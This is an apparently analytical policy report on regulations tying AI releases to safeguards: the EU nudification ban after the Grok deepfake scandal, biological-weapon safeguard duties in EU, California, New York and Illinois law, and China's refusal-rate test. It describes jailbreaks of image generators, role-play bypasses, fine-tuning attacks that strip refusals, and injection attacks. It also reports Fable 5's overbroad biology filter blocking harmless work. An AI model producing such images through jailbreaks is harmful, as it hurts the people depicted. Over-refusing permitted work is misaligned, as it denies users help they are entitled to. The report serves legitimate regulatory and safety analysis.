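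X restricted Grok's image editing on 14 January. BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026) cites a Politico report that the change did not apply to people using Grok's built-in assistant. If so, the restriction did little, because users could switch to the assistant.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that month, and the Philippines followed. All three restored access within weeks, after the company gave assurances about its safeguards. Indonesia accepted a letter from X describing new measures, but made its permission expressly conditional and kept the right to block Grok again. The US Commerce Secretary later did much the same with Fable 5.

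Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, began investigating X in January, and California's attorney general began investigating xAI. The European Commission investigated X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* argued that the DSA would fulfil its potential only if that investigation produced results. It added that the DSA can apply to an AI tool built into a large platform, as Grok was, but may not apply to a standalone undressing app.

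Michael McNamara, one of the two members who led the European Parliament's work on the ban, described this gap to Euronews (2026) as a perceived "lacuna in the law". Legislators filled it by adding the ban to a package of amendments otherwise meant to simplify the AI Act.

### Which images count

The European Union's regulation covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity. Consent must be explicit and relate to the generation itself, so someone who posts a holiday photo online has not consented to an undressed version of it. The preamble excludes cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, as well as realistic pictures of partly undressed people whose intimate parts are covered and who are not engaged in sexual activity.

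This last exclusion leaves much of what caused the outcry in January outside the ban. Many of Grok's pictures put women in bikinis or underwear, and such pictures can be included in the campaign group's estimate of sexualised images without falling under Article 5. A company could therefore meet the new standard and still offer a tool that makes the kind of pictures Grok made of many of its victims, though other laws may forbid them.

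The ban on child sexual abuse material does not depend on a real, identifiable child. It extends to wholly synthetic material.

### The test for providers

Under the AI Act, a provider is essentially anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name. A provider can break the new rule in two ways.

An image generator is banned, first, if its "intended purpose" is to generate the forbidden material. Under the AI Act, that purpose depends on what the provider writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Safeguards against misuse are no defence, because generating the material is the intended use. A provider can still lawfully offer a tool for making intimate images with consent, but according to the preamble, it should have reliable means of collecting and demonstrating the consent of the person shown.

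Second, the regulation bans a system built for other purposes if the forbidden material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system's safeguards are not good enough.

An outcome is foreseeable if the provider should have expected it from the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user features. A feature for editing photographs of people is an obvious warning sign. Now that Grok has been used to undress people in photographs, a company offering such a feature will struggle to claim that it didn't expect users to try the same.

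"Reproducible" excludes flukes, but the regulation does not say how often a request must succeed. If a prompt works in 5% of attempts, a user who tries it 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one image (1 − 0.95^20). An authority might call that result unreliable if it looked at single requests, but would call it reproducible if it looked at what a persistent user can obtain. The second reading fits the purpose of the ban better, because one image is enough to harm the person in it.

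The outcome must also be possible "without requiring significant technical modification" of the system. A jailbreak prompt doesn't modify the system, so outcomes produced by jailbreaking meet this condition. The condition mainly protects developers of open-weight models from responsibility for what people do with a model after downloading and significantly modifying it.

If all of this is true of a system, its provider needs safeguards that are both reasonable and adequate. Under the preamble, measures must be reasonable "for the specific AI system". This wording refers to the system, not the company's budget, so a small firm with a powerful image model can't easily argue that proper filters cost too much. To be adequate, the measures must work, so copying competitors' filters is not enough if those filters are poor.

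The safeguards must "reliably prevent" the material and correct misuse that the provider observes or hears about. The preamble's list of preventive measures begins with data cleaning, which here would mean removing unsuitable images from the training data before the model is trained. The list also includes refusal training, filters, restrictions on use and procedures for acting on complaints. These are only examples, and the regulation sets no required refusal rate.

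### From "effective" to "reasonable and adequate"

In the Parliament's earlier version, a system escaped the ban if it had "effective" measures to stop users from making the images. Read strictly, this came close to requiring a result, because a measure that lets the image through has not been effective. By May, when the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal, the test had shifted to the provider's effort. It was now whether the provider had taken "reasonable safety measures", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026).

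The final text combines the two by requiring reasonable and adequate measures to reliably prevent the material. A provider can therefore avoid the ban despite an occasional failure, but showing that it tried is not enough.

AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, had argued for more protection for providers. It said they should not be liable for misuse by third parties or for jailbreaks if they had taken appropriate precautions and their systems did not explicitly facilitate such images. Koever reports the group's warning that holding open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse would cripple free research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it.

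The argument is partly right, because nobody can foresee every use of a general image model, and the final text holds providers responsible only for misuse that they could reasonably foresee. But legislators did not adopt the general exemption for jailbreaks that AlgorithmWatch wanted. Under the preamble, foreseeable ways around a safeguard count in deciding whether it is adequate. This seems reasonable, because otherwise a provider could install a filter that is easy to defeat and blame the users who defeat it.

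### Three image generators

A provider may not offer an app in the EU that it advertises as able to undress anyone in a photograph, because generating the forbidden images is the app's intended purpose. Blocking celebrities' names or limiting free users to three pictures would not change this. If the provider changed its advertising to call the app an art tool, an authority could still rely on the app's features and how easily it produces the images as evidence of that purpose.

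The second, a general image model whose filter fails on simple prompts, is probably unlawful too. Anyone can repeat the failures without technical modification, and a filter that ordinary users get past does not reliably prevent sexual images of real people. The provider might reply that leading companies have the same problem. Koever notes that OpenAI and Google block requests to show a person nude but that users can get round the blocks. In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Mindgard had got nude and violent images from Grok with a simple prompt that never explicitly asked for them. The same trick had worked on ChatGPT.

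Those tests alone do not show that either system would fall under the ban. The ban does not cover nude images of invented women, and Axios does not say that the women in the Grok images were identifiable. An authority would have to check whether the trick also works on photographs of real people. If it does, it is a poor defence that other systems have the same weakness, because the measures must reduce the likelihood of the forbidden images as well as match the state of the art.

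How the company responds also matters. A security firm reported a flaw in ChatGPT that allowed users to create intimate images, and OpenAI fixed it. A provider that quickly fixes such a flaw meets its duty to correct misuse, but it may still have broken its duty to prevent misuse if basic testing would have found the flaw.

The third model fails only after specialists have worked on it for weeks. As long as their result is hard to repeat, the model is probably lawful, because the forbidden images are neither an easily reproducible outcome nor evidence of inadequate safeguards. But the specialists may find one paragraph of text that works for anybody. Publishing it can make previously adequate safeguards inadequate, because the effort of finding it hardly matters once anyone can use it. The model is then in much the same position as the second one until the provider blocks the technique.

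### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor or update the copies that people have downloaded. The preamble therefore requires only corrections that are reasonable given how the provider released the system, for example as open source.

Koever explains that if someone deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, the law treats the result as a new system for which that person is liable. This rule is less useful when the person is anonymous or outside the EU.

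The regulation does not define "significant" changes, and it is difficult to say which ones qualify. Retraining a model on thousands of explicit pictures probably does. But someone else may already have done that work and packaged it as a small file, which a beginner can add to the original model in a few minutes. Adding the file has a large effect on the model but takes the user very little effort. If authorities judge changes by the user's effort, developers of open models will have to make their safeguards much harder to remove. Whether some open image models can stay on the EU market may depend on how authorities interpret the term.

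Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Targeted and Ignored* that the ban also cover misuse of open-weight models. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, whom the sites depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes. These findings show how widespread the harm is, but not how much of it comes from open-weight models, so they do not settle whether developers of those models should bear more of the responsibility.

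### Users and fines

Deployers, the AI Act's term for those who use an AI system, violate the ban only if they use a system in order to generate the forbidden material. An advertising agency that uses a badly protected image generator to make shoe advertisements does not violate it, even if the provider does or the generator accidentally produces an intimate image. A deployer who jailbreaks a well-protected system to make a nude image of a colleague does violate the ban, although the system remains lawful.

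The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities, so *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) goes too far in saying that the ban covers anyone who uses an app to make these images. A pupil who makes a fake nude image of a classmate at home would generally be liable under criminal or privacy law instead.

Large companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €700 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the limit is the lower of the two amounts (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), so an undressing app with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000. Many dedicated undressing apps come from small operators, so the heaviest fines are a greater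 threat to general-purpose providers with weak filters than to these apps. Losing access to the market is probably a greater threat to the small operators than a fine.

Koever adds that when a general chatbot fails the test, the ban applies to the part of the system that generates the forbidden content. A provider could then comply by switching off image editing while keeping the rest of the chatbot available.

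### Testing for child abuse imagery

A provider can hardly show that its safeguards work without trying to make them fail. For intimate images of adults, it can test with photographs of people who have consented. Nobody can consent to images of child abuse, and a tester who generates one may commit a crime.

In November 2025, the British government announced a way round this, an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that lets ministers authorise testers to check whether a model can produce this material. Testers could include AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes child abuse images. They can then find weaknesses before a release, whereas the charity previously had to wait until the images appeared online. The children's charity NSPCC welcomed the change but wanted testing to be compulsory. As announced, the rules made testing lawful but did not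 require it before a model's release.

The EU leaves it to member states to decide whether developers may test their safeguards by trying to generate prohibited images. Its ban makes an exception where national law recognises a "without right" defence, meaning that the person had lawful authority for what would otherwise be an offence. The preamble says that this can include red-teaming to check whether a system complies with the ban. A developer in a country without such a defence must have safeguards that demonstrably work, but may not be allowed to test them in the most direct way. It might have to test its filters on written requests with the image generator disconnected, which would not show what the model generates when a request gets through.

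### Guidance and first steps

National market surveillance authorities are the main enforcers of the ban, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). In Germany, this is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator. Koever reports that it has received more than 40 new staff positions for its AI work. The Commission's AI Office coordinates the national authorities.

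The Commission published draft guidelines on the two bans on the day the bans took effect and invited comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Providers had known the wording of the bans since July, but they had to comply before they had final guidance on what it means.

The Commission first looked at distribution, using the DSA on 2 December to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how undressing apps reach people through their services and what they have done to limit this. Removing an app from the main stores may work faster than pursuing a small company abroad. The requests are not findings that anyone has broken Article 5.

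Some distribution happens outside these large services. Shultz and colleagues found 22 members of the European Parliament on "gateway" sites, which put a link to an undressing app next to a politician's biography or portrait. These sites generate no images, so their owners may not count as providers of an AI system. The researchers want the ban extended to cover them. They also propose duties for the payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars that these businesses rely on.

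## Does any law tie release to refusing help with biological weapons?

No EU or US law in force directly makes refusing to help with biological weapons a condition of releasing an AI model, but some laws can have that effect indirectly. EU law requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks, and California law requires large developers to follow the safety policies they publish. A company that has promised to release a model only with working safeguards can therefore break the law by releasing it without them. New York and Illinois have passed laws like California's, but neither takes effect until 1 January 2027.

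### The EU's duties for the most powerful models

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate that risk. It presumes that a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the rules described below state in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

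The Act does not list answers that such a model must refuse. The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice has more detailed rules. A company that signs this chapter defines tiers of risk, based on what a model can do, and the safeguards that each tier requires. It then tests the model and estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from risks that must include chemical and biological attacks. Finally, it decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case people get round the safeguards.

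The company may release the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. The safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which includes jailbreaking.

This comes close to a safeguard condition, but refusals are only one way to meet it. Training a model to refuse is part of one of the chapter's eight examples of safeguards. Others include cleaning the training data, filtering inputs and outputs, and limiting access to vetted users. A provider could in principle offer a model that answers every biology question, as long as only vetted laboratories could use it. It could hardly do this with a public chatbot capable of helping someone make a weapon.

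Developers of open-weight models face a harder test because their safeguards must also withstand fine-tuning attacks, in which someone retrains a downloaded model to remove its refusals.

The company itself judges whether the risk is acceptable. Before the release, it must send the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies the decision, describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and lists the topics on which the model should refuse instructions. The release does not need the AI Office's approval. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

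The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request information, obtain access to models and have them recalled, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Next Web reported in August that it can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials could therefore test a public chatbot, find that a simple jailbreak unlocks serious help with a biological weapon, and keep the chatbot off the EU market until the provider fixes the flaw. However, they would be acting after release, and would have to show that the provider had failed to mitigate a systemic risk, because a failed refusal is not in itself an offence under the Act.

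### California's enforceable promises

California's SB 53 covers a narrower set of harms. The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" to include the risk that a model will give expert-level help with creating or releasing a biological weapon. The definition applies only if the model would also materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

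The definition excludes information that anyone can find in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the statute's term for a general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore let its model explain textbook virology, but it cannot invoke the exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot would give the same answer. That kind of comparison was Anthropic's main argument in the June dispute over Fable 5 and hacking, and it would be a much weaker defence here.

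A large developer's framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies, and how it reviews their adequacy when deciding whether to deploy a model. The legislature let each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows only the Attorney General to sue over a breach. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest company that counts as large. Such a company would probably worry more about the damage a public lawsuit would do to its reputation.

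A company can also change the promises in its framework. SB 53 requires it to publish a materially modified framework, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. Read literally, this rule would let a developer weaken its framework, release a model that the old version would have blocked, and explain the change a few weeks later. The state might argue that the old framework, still on the company's website, had become a misleading statement, which SB 53 separately forbids.

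*Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) reports that Anthropic, which supported the law, argued that it stops companies from "quietly" abandoning their transparency commitments later. That is a fair description of the law's effect, since a company can still abandon a safeguard openly if it gives its reasons.

### The ban New York dropped

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, came closer to a direct condition. It would have required large developers to implement "appropriate safeguards" before deploying a model, and forbidden them to deploy one if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from causes that included biological weapons. The Attorney General could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation,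 up to $30 million for later ones, and a court order against the developer.

A court applying the ban to a public chatbot would almost certainly have had to consider refusals, even though the ban did not mention them. If a model can help build a biological weapon, the risk of releasing it depends largely on how well its safeguards stop it from giving users that help.

New York has since dropped its ban on unreasonably risky deployment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act on 19 December 2025, and on 27 March 2026 she signed a replacement negotiated with legislators, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the original provisions and contains neither the ban nor the general duty to have appropriate safeguards. The original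 was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after it became law. On a literal reading, the ban was therefore in force for eight days, until the replacement moved the starting date to 1 January 2027.

New York's final RAISE Act largely follows California's law. A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's wording is slightly stricter because the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, rather than how the developer "approaches" it, as in California. A vague framework may therefore be harder to defend in New York.

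Under the final act, a large developer may not deploy a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a developer could file a complete one even if its model had no refusal safeguards.

### The Illinois audits

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that it goes further than the other two by requiring independent audits. The disclosure and whistleblower rules start on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

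The details below come from an engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed act. Each year, a large developer must hire an auditor that has experience using experts in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor unredacted versions of its published documents and anything else the audit reasonably requires.

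The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

These audits should make a false promise much riskier. Suppose a company's framework says that a classifier checks every biology question, but engineers have switched it off for some business customers to save money. Outsiders might not notice, but an auditor with access to the company's internal records probably would. The audits would do less about weak promises, because an auditor checks compliance with the framework and the act's other duties, so a company that promises little can pass easily.

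### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, compared 12 published company policies, nine of which included conditions for halting deployment.

OpenAI's policy, as METR quoted it in December 2025, has two thresholds for biological and chemical risks. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, so a new model can reach the threshold even if other chatbots are equally helpful. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to equipment and complete the whole engineering process without human intervention.

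OpenAI has committed not to deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a model that reaches the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI decides what is sufficient, but the commitment is still a condition on release.

Anthropic's current policy is less firm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

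- The lower one covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic promises safety classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, controls on which trusted users are exempt from them, red-teaming, and rewards for people who report flaws.
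- The higher one covers models that can replace the scarce specialists needed to develop new weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as for the lower threshold, applied to a wider range of uses.

For the lower threshold, Anthropic expects to meet a stricter standard it recommends to the industry, which requires developers to make a strong case that jailbreakers cannot reliably get past their measures. But it says it cannot guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

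Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. In February 2026, the company separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It now commits to following the industry-wide recommendations only where it can be confident that its competitors are doing so too.

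The argument has some merit, since one company's pause does not stop another from releasing a more dangerous model. But an attorney general can check a promise not to deploy against a model's release, and would find it much harder to prove that a company broke a promise that depends on its own confidence in what its rivals are doing.

Anthropic also describes its scaling policy as voluntary and addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, announced in December 2025. That framework is the obvious basis for a claim that the company broke its own rules. The state might still argue that the scaling policy also counts as a framework, because SB 53 defines the term broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 also bans materially false statements about managing those risks, wherever a company makes them, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

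These policies can change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The 26 May version, issued two weeks before Fable 5 came out, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic, 2026).

### Fable 5's biology filter

Companies decide much of this alone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Anthropic found in its own tests that the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user "significant uplift", meaning abilities they could not find elsewhere. It therefore blocked almost all biology questions at launch. Anthropic said the alternative was to delay the whole release by weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

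The broad filter blocked far more than weapons research. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reports that users complained that harmless requests had stopped their sessions halfway through a task, and that one observer joked that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

The August update cut these blocks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Fable 5 can now explain laboratory results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and give doctors more help with clinical work. It still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5, because the same knowledge can serve medicine or weapons. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic accepts that these limits mean Fable 5 can't yet be used for professional biology research or drug development, and it offers vetted life scientists other Claude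 models with more permissive safeguards.

Anthropic does not appear to have needed any authority's approval to loosen the classifier. It says it consulted experts inside and outside the company but does not mention a regulator. SB 53 requires a new transparency report only for a new or substantially modified model, and Anthropic retrained a separate classifier without announcing any change to Fable 5 itself. The EU code requires a company to reassess its framework if its safeguards have become materially less effective. Anthropic could argue that its safeguards had not, because it checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and ambiguous research questions. Outsiders cannot verify this because the announcement does not give a figure for the harmful questions the classifier misses.

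The US Commerce Department had more practical influence than any of these laws. It had lifted its export order on Fable 5 only five weeks earlier and kept the right to reimpose it, so Anthropic had a strong reason to avoid surprising officials. But none of the commitments Anthropic made public in June required it to get permission before adjusting a biology filter.

A company that blocks too much loses customers but runs little legal risk under these laws. A recital in the EU code does encourage developers to reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", but it sets no limit on false positives.

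### How much is the refused help worth?

The case for strict biology filters depends on how much a model's help would improve someone's chances of making a weapon. METR records that in early 2025 OpenAI thought its deep research system, without safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), tested a related question by having 153 novices attempt a core set of biology tasks in a laboratory. Help from AI models available in mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether participants completed the set.

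This trial is better evidence about practical help than a written test, because people can understand a protocol and still fail to carry it out. It suggests that refusals by mid-2025 models were denying complete beginners less help than many people feared. But the lack of a statistically significant result does not rule out a modest benefit, and the trial did not measure how much a trained biologist could gain.

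The trial is also a poor guide to Fable 5, which is about a year newer and, according to Anthropic, better than experts at some tasks. Anthropic based its finding of significant uplift on its own capability assessments, and its August announcement cites no comparable laboratory trial. The EU code lists studies of how much a model helps people as one way a company can evaluate risk, but does not require them. Until someone repeats the experiment with a model as capable as Fable 5, regulators will have to rely heavily on the developer's judgement of how dangerous the blocked answers are.

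## Which rules fix a refusal rate or a refusal protocol?

Under China's safety standard for public AI services, a model should refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. California and New York set no refusal rate for companion chatbots, which can act as a user's friend or romantic partner. They let these chatbots operate only if they have a protocol for dealing with suicide and self-harm.

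### Filing a service in China

Companies in China must file a generative AI service with the authorities if it could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Article 17 of the main rules, the Interim Measures of 2023, requires a security assessment. According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, SAC/TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (February 2024), usually called TC260-003, set a clear standard for that assessment. A provider tests its service against TC260-003 and submits a report when it files. If the provider builds on another company's foundation model, that model must already be on file.

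For the refusal test, the provider writes two banks of at least 500 questions each. The first bank contains questions the model should refuse, with at least 20 on each of 17 risks. Eight of the risks are kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion of state power or promoting obscenity, and the other nine are kinds of discrimination. The second bank contains questions the model should answer, including some on China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. The provider then draws at least 300 questions at random from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions drawn from the first bank and at most 5% of those drawn from the second.

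The 5% limit on false positives prevents a provider from reaching a 95% refusal rate with a model that refuses to discuss anything political. It is unusual, because the European and American rules on biological weapons and sexual images set no such limit.

A separate test covers 31 risks, including copyright infringement and breaches of privacy. The provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must contain none of these risks. The test applies to the model's output before any other processing, so a filter that catches bad answers before they reach the user does not improve the score.

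The provider can run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. For an in-house assessment, the people responsible for the company, the safety assessment and the assessment's legal part must all sign the report. A provider that misses a requirement can report that it "does not conform" and either show that other measures achieve the same effect or describe how it plans to comply. The overall conclusion is then "partially meets the requirements". SAC/TC260 does not specify what the authorities should do with such a report, so a model that refuses only 93% of the forbidden questions is not automatically barred.

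### The national standard of 2025

A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Its main text sets no numerical refusal rate (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). A model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or obviously meant to draw out illegal or unhealthy content, and it must answer all others. The 95% and 5% figures are now in an appendix of assessment methods marked "for Reference", under which people check the refusals by hand. The 90% requirement for safe answers is still in the main text.

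The whole standard, *GB/T 45654-2025*, is also recommended rather than mandatory, according to a website that sells Chinese standards. The 95% figure is therefore a less strict legal limit than it looks, though officials can still use it to judge a filing. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which published the English translation, thinks it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

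Providers are expected to update both question banks at least once a month. They must also have a system for repeating the safety assessment after important model updates, but the standard sets no interval for repeating the refusal test if the model stays the same.

### What 300 questions can show

With a sample of only 300 forbidden questions, a substandard model can pass by chance. To pass, a model may answer no more than 15 of the 300. Suppose its true refusal rate is 93%, so it answers 7% of such questions. It will answer 21 of the 300 on average, but the number varies between samples, with a standard deviation of √(300 × 0.07 × 0.93), or about 4.4. The model therefore has about a 10% chance of answering 15 or fewer and passing.

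A model whose true refusal rate is exactly 95% fails by chance more than 40% of the time. A careful provider would therefore aim for about 97%, because a model with that rate passes about 98% of the time.

The 2024 document does not limit how many samples a provider may draw before it reports a result. With five independent samples, the 93% model has about a 40% chance of passing at least once. Larger samples would help more than a stricter threshold, because with 1,000 questions the same model would pass less than 1% of the time.

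The 95% is also an average over all 17 risks, so a model can pass even if it never refuses a question about one of them. Suppose a bank has 500 questions, 20 of them about ethnic hatred, and a model answers those 20 but refuses the other 480. A random draw of 300 will include about 12 of the 20, so the model will score about 96% and usually pass. A separate minimum for each risk would prevent this, but would need far more than 20 questions per risk to be reliable.

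The 2024 document tells providers to watch for the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, but the 17 risks covered by the refusal test include neither, so a model could score 100% without being asked about pathogens.

### Why the score says little about jailbreaks

The test measures how a model responds to questions that its own provider wrote. Someone trying to get past the safeguards writes their own questions and can keep rewording them until the model answers. A model might refuse all 300 questions as written and answer every one of them when the user adds a paragraph of role play. Drawing questions at random gives a representative sample of the bank, which may not represent what an attacker would try. To measure how well a model resists deliberate bypass, testers have to adapt their prompts when it refuses.

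A provider can also train its model on questions much like those in the test. The national standard suggests improving the model with a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, then testing it again. This is sensible engineering, but the standard does not require the final test to use different questions. Monthly updates help only if the new questions differ enough from those the model was trained on.

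The Chinese rules deal with deliberate attacks through procedures instead. Providers must continuously monitor user input for malicious content such as injection attacks, which are attempts to take control of a model with hidden instructions. They must also act against users who persist in entering forbidden input. The 2024 document called for measures such as suspending service after three forbidden inputs in a row or five in one day. The 2025 standard lets each provider choose and announce its own limits. Neither document sets a maximum success rate for attacks.

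### California's condition for companion chatbots

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or SB 243, has applied since the start of 2026. Under it, an operator must not let a companion chatbot engage with users "unless the operator maintains a protocol" for preventing it from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website.

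The law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts some bots, such as those used only for customer service. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it may well cover a general assistant that remembers its users, even if its developer never advertised it as a companion.

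An operator clearly breaches the law if it offers a companion chatbot with no protocol, leaves the crisis referral out of the protocol, or keeps the protocol secret. A single harmful answer is harder to classify, because the law requires the operator to maintain a procedure for preventing such answers, not to prevent every one. A court might still find that an operator did not "maintain" a protocol if its detection software had been broken for months.

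Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this right has drawn attention because it could lead to significant damages claims. The plaintiff must still connect the injury to the violation. If a chatbot encouraged someone to harm themselves while a reasonable protocol was running, the family might have a stronger case under ordinary liability law, which SB 243 leaves intact.

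From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they have. They must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation, which the law firm ZwillGen takes to mean that simple keyword filtering will not be enough. A referral count does not measure how many people in crisis the system missed.

### New York's version

The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) makes it unlawful to provide an AI companion "unless such AI companion contains a protocol to take reasonable efforts" to detect and address users' expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service. The law took effect on 5 November 2025, two months before California's.

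Only California's protocol is plainly about refusals, because it mainly covers what the chatbot produces. New York's is triggered by what the user types. In New York, a companion chatbot that displayed a hotline number and then answered a question about suicide methods would have met the referral requirement, though the attorney general could argue that it had not made reasonable efforts to "address" the danger.

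Under the New York State Senate's *Enforcement* (2025), the attorney general can ask a court to stop a violation and impose penalties of up to $15,000 a day. An operator that ran without a protocol for 30 days could owe $450,000 even if nobody was hurt. The attorney general can also act when an operator is about to break the law. New York can therefore step in earlier than a Californian plaintiff, but only if a public official decides to, because the section does not give injured users a right to sue.

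Governor Kathy Hochul first reminded AI companies in an open letter that the law was in effect, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025). A year later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit for AI safety, digital scams and privacy (*New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats*, 2026). Neither step penalised anyone. In October 2026, James and other attorneys general also asked a bankruptcy court to require child-safety and privacy protections in any sale of the chatbot company Character.AI (*New York AG seeks child safety and privacy safeguards in Character.AI bankruptcy*, 2026).

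### One weak detector under each approach

Suppose a companion chatbot recognises only 60% of users who express suicidal thoughts, and gives those users a hotline number but the other 40% nothing. In California, its operator may still meet the condition, because it can point to a published protocol with the required referral. New York's attorney general has a better argument against the operator, since detection this weak may not amount to reasonable efforts if competitors do much better. But a court would have to decide what counts as reasonable, much as European authorities will with the "reasonable and adequate" safeguards required of image generators.

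A numerical test would expose the problem at once if its questions included messages like those that people in crisis send. China's refusal test might not include any. The closest item on its list, endangering someone's physical or mental health, is among the 31 risks in the looser 90% test but not among the 17 that the refusal bank must cover. A refusal score also doesn't measure what the chatbot does after refusing, so a flat refusal would count as a success even though a person considering suicide needs to be put in touch with someone who can help.

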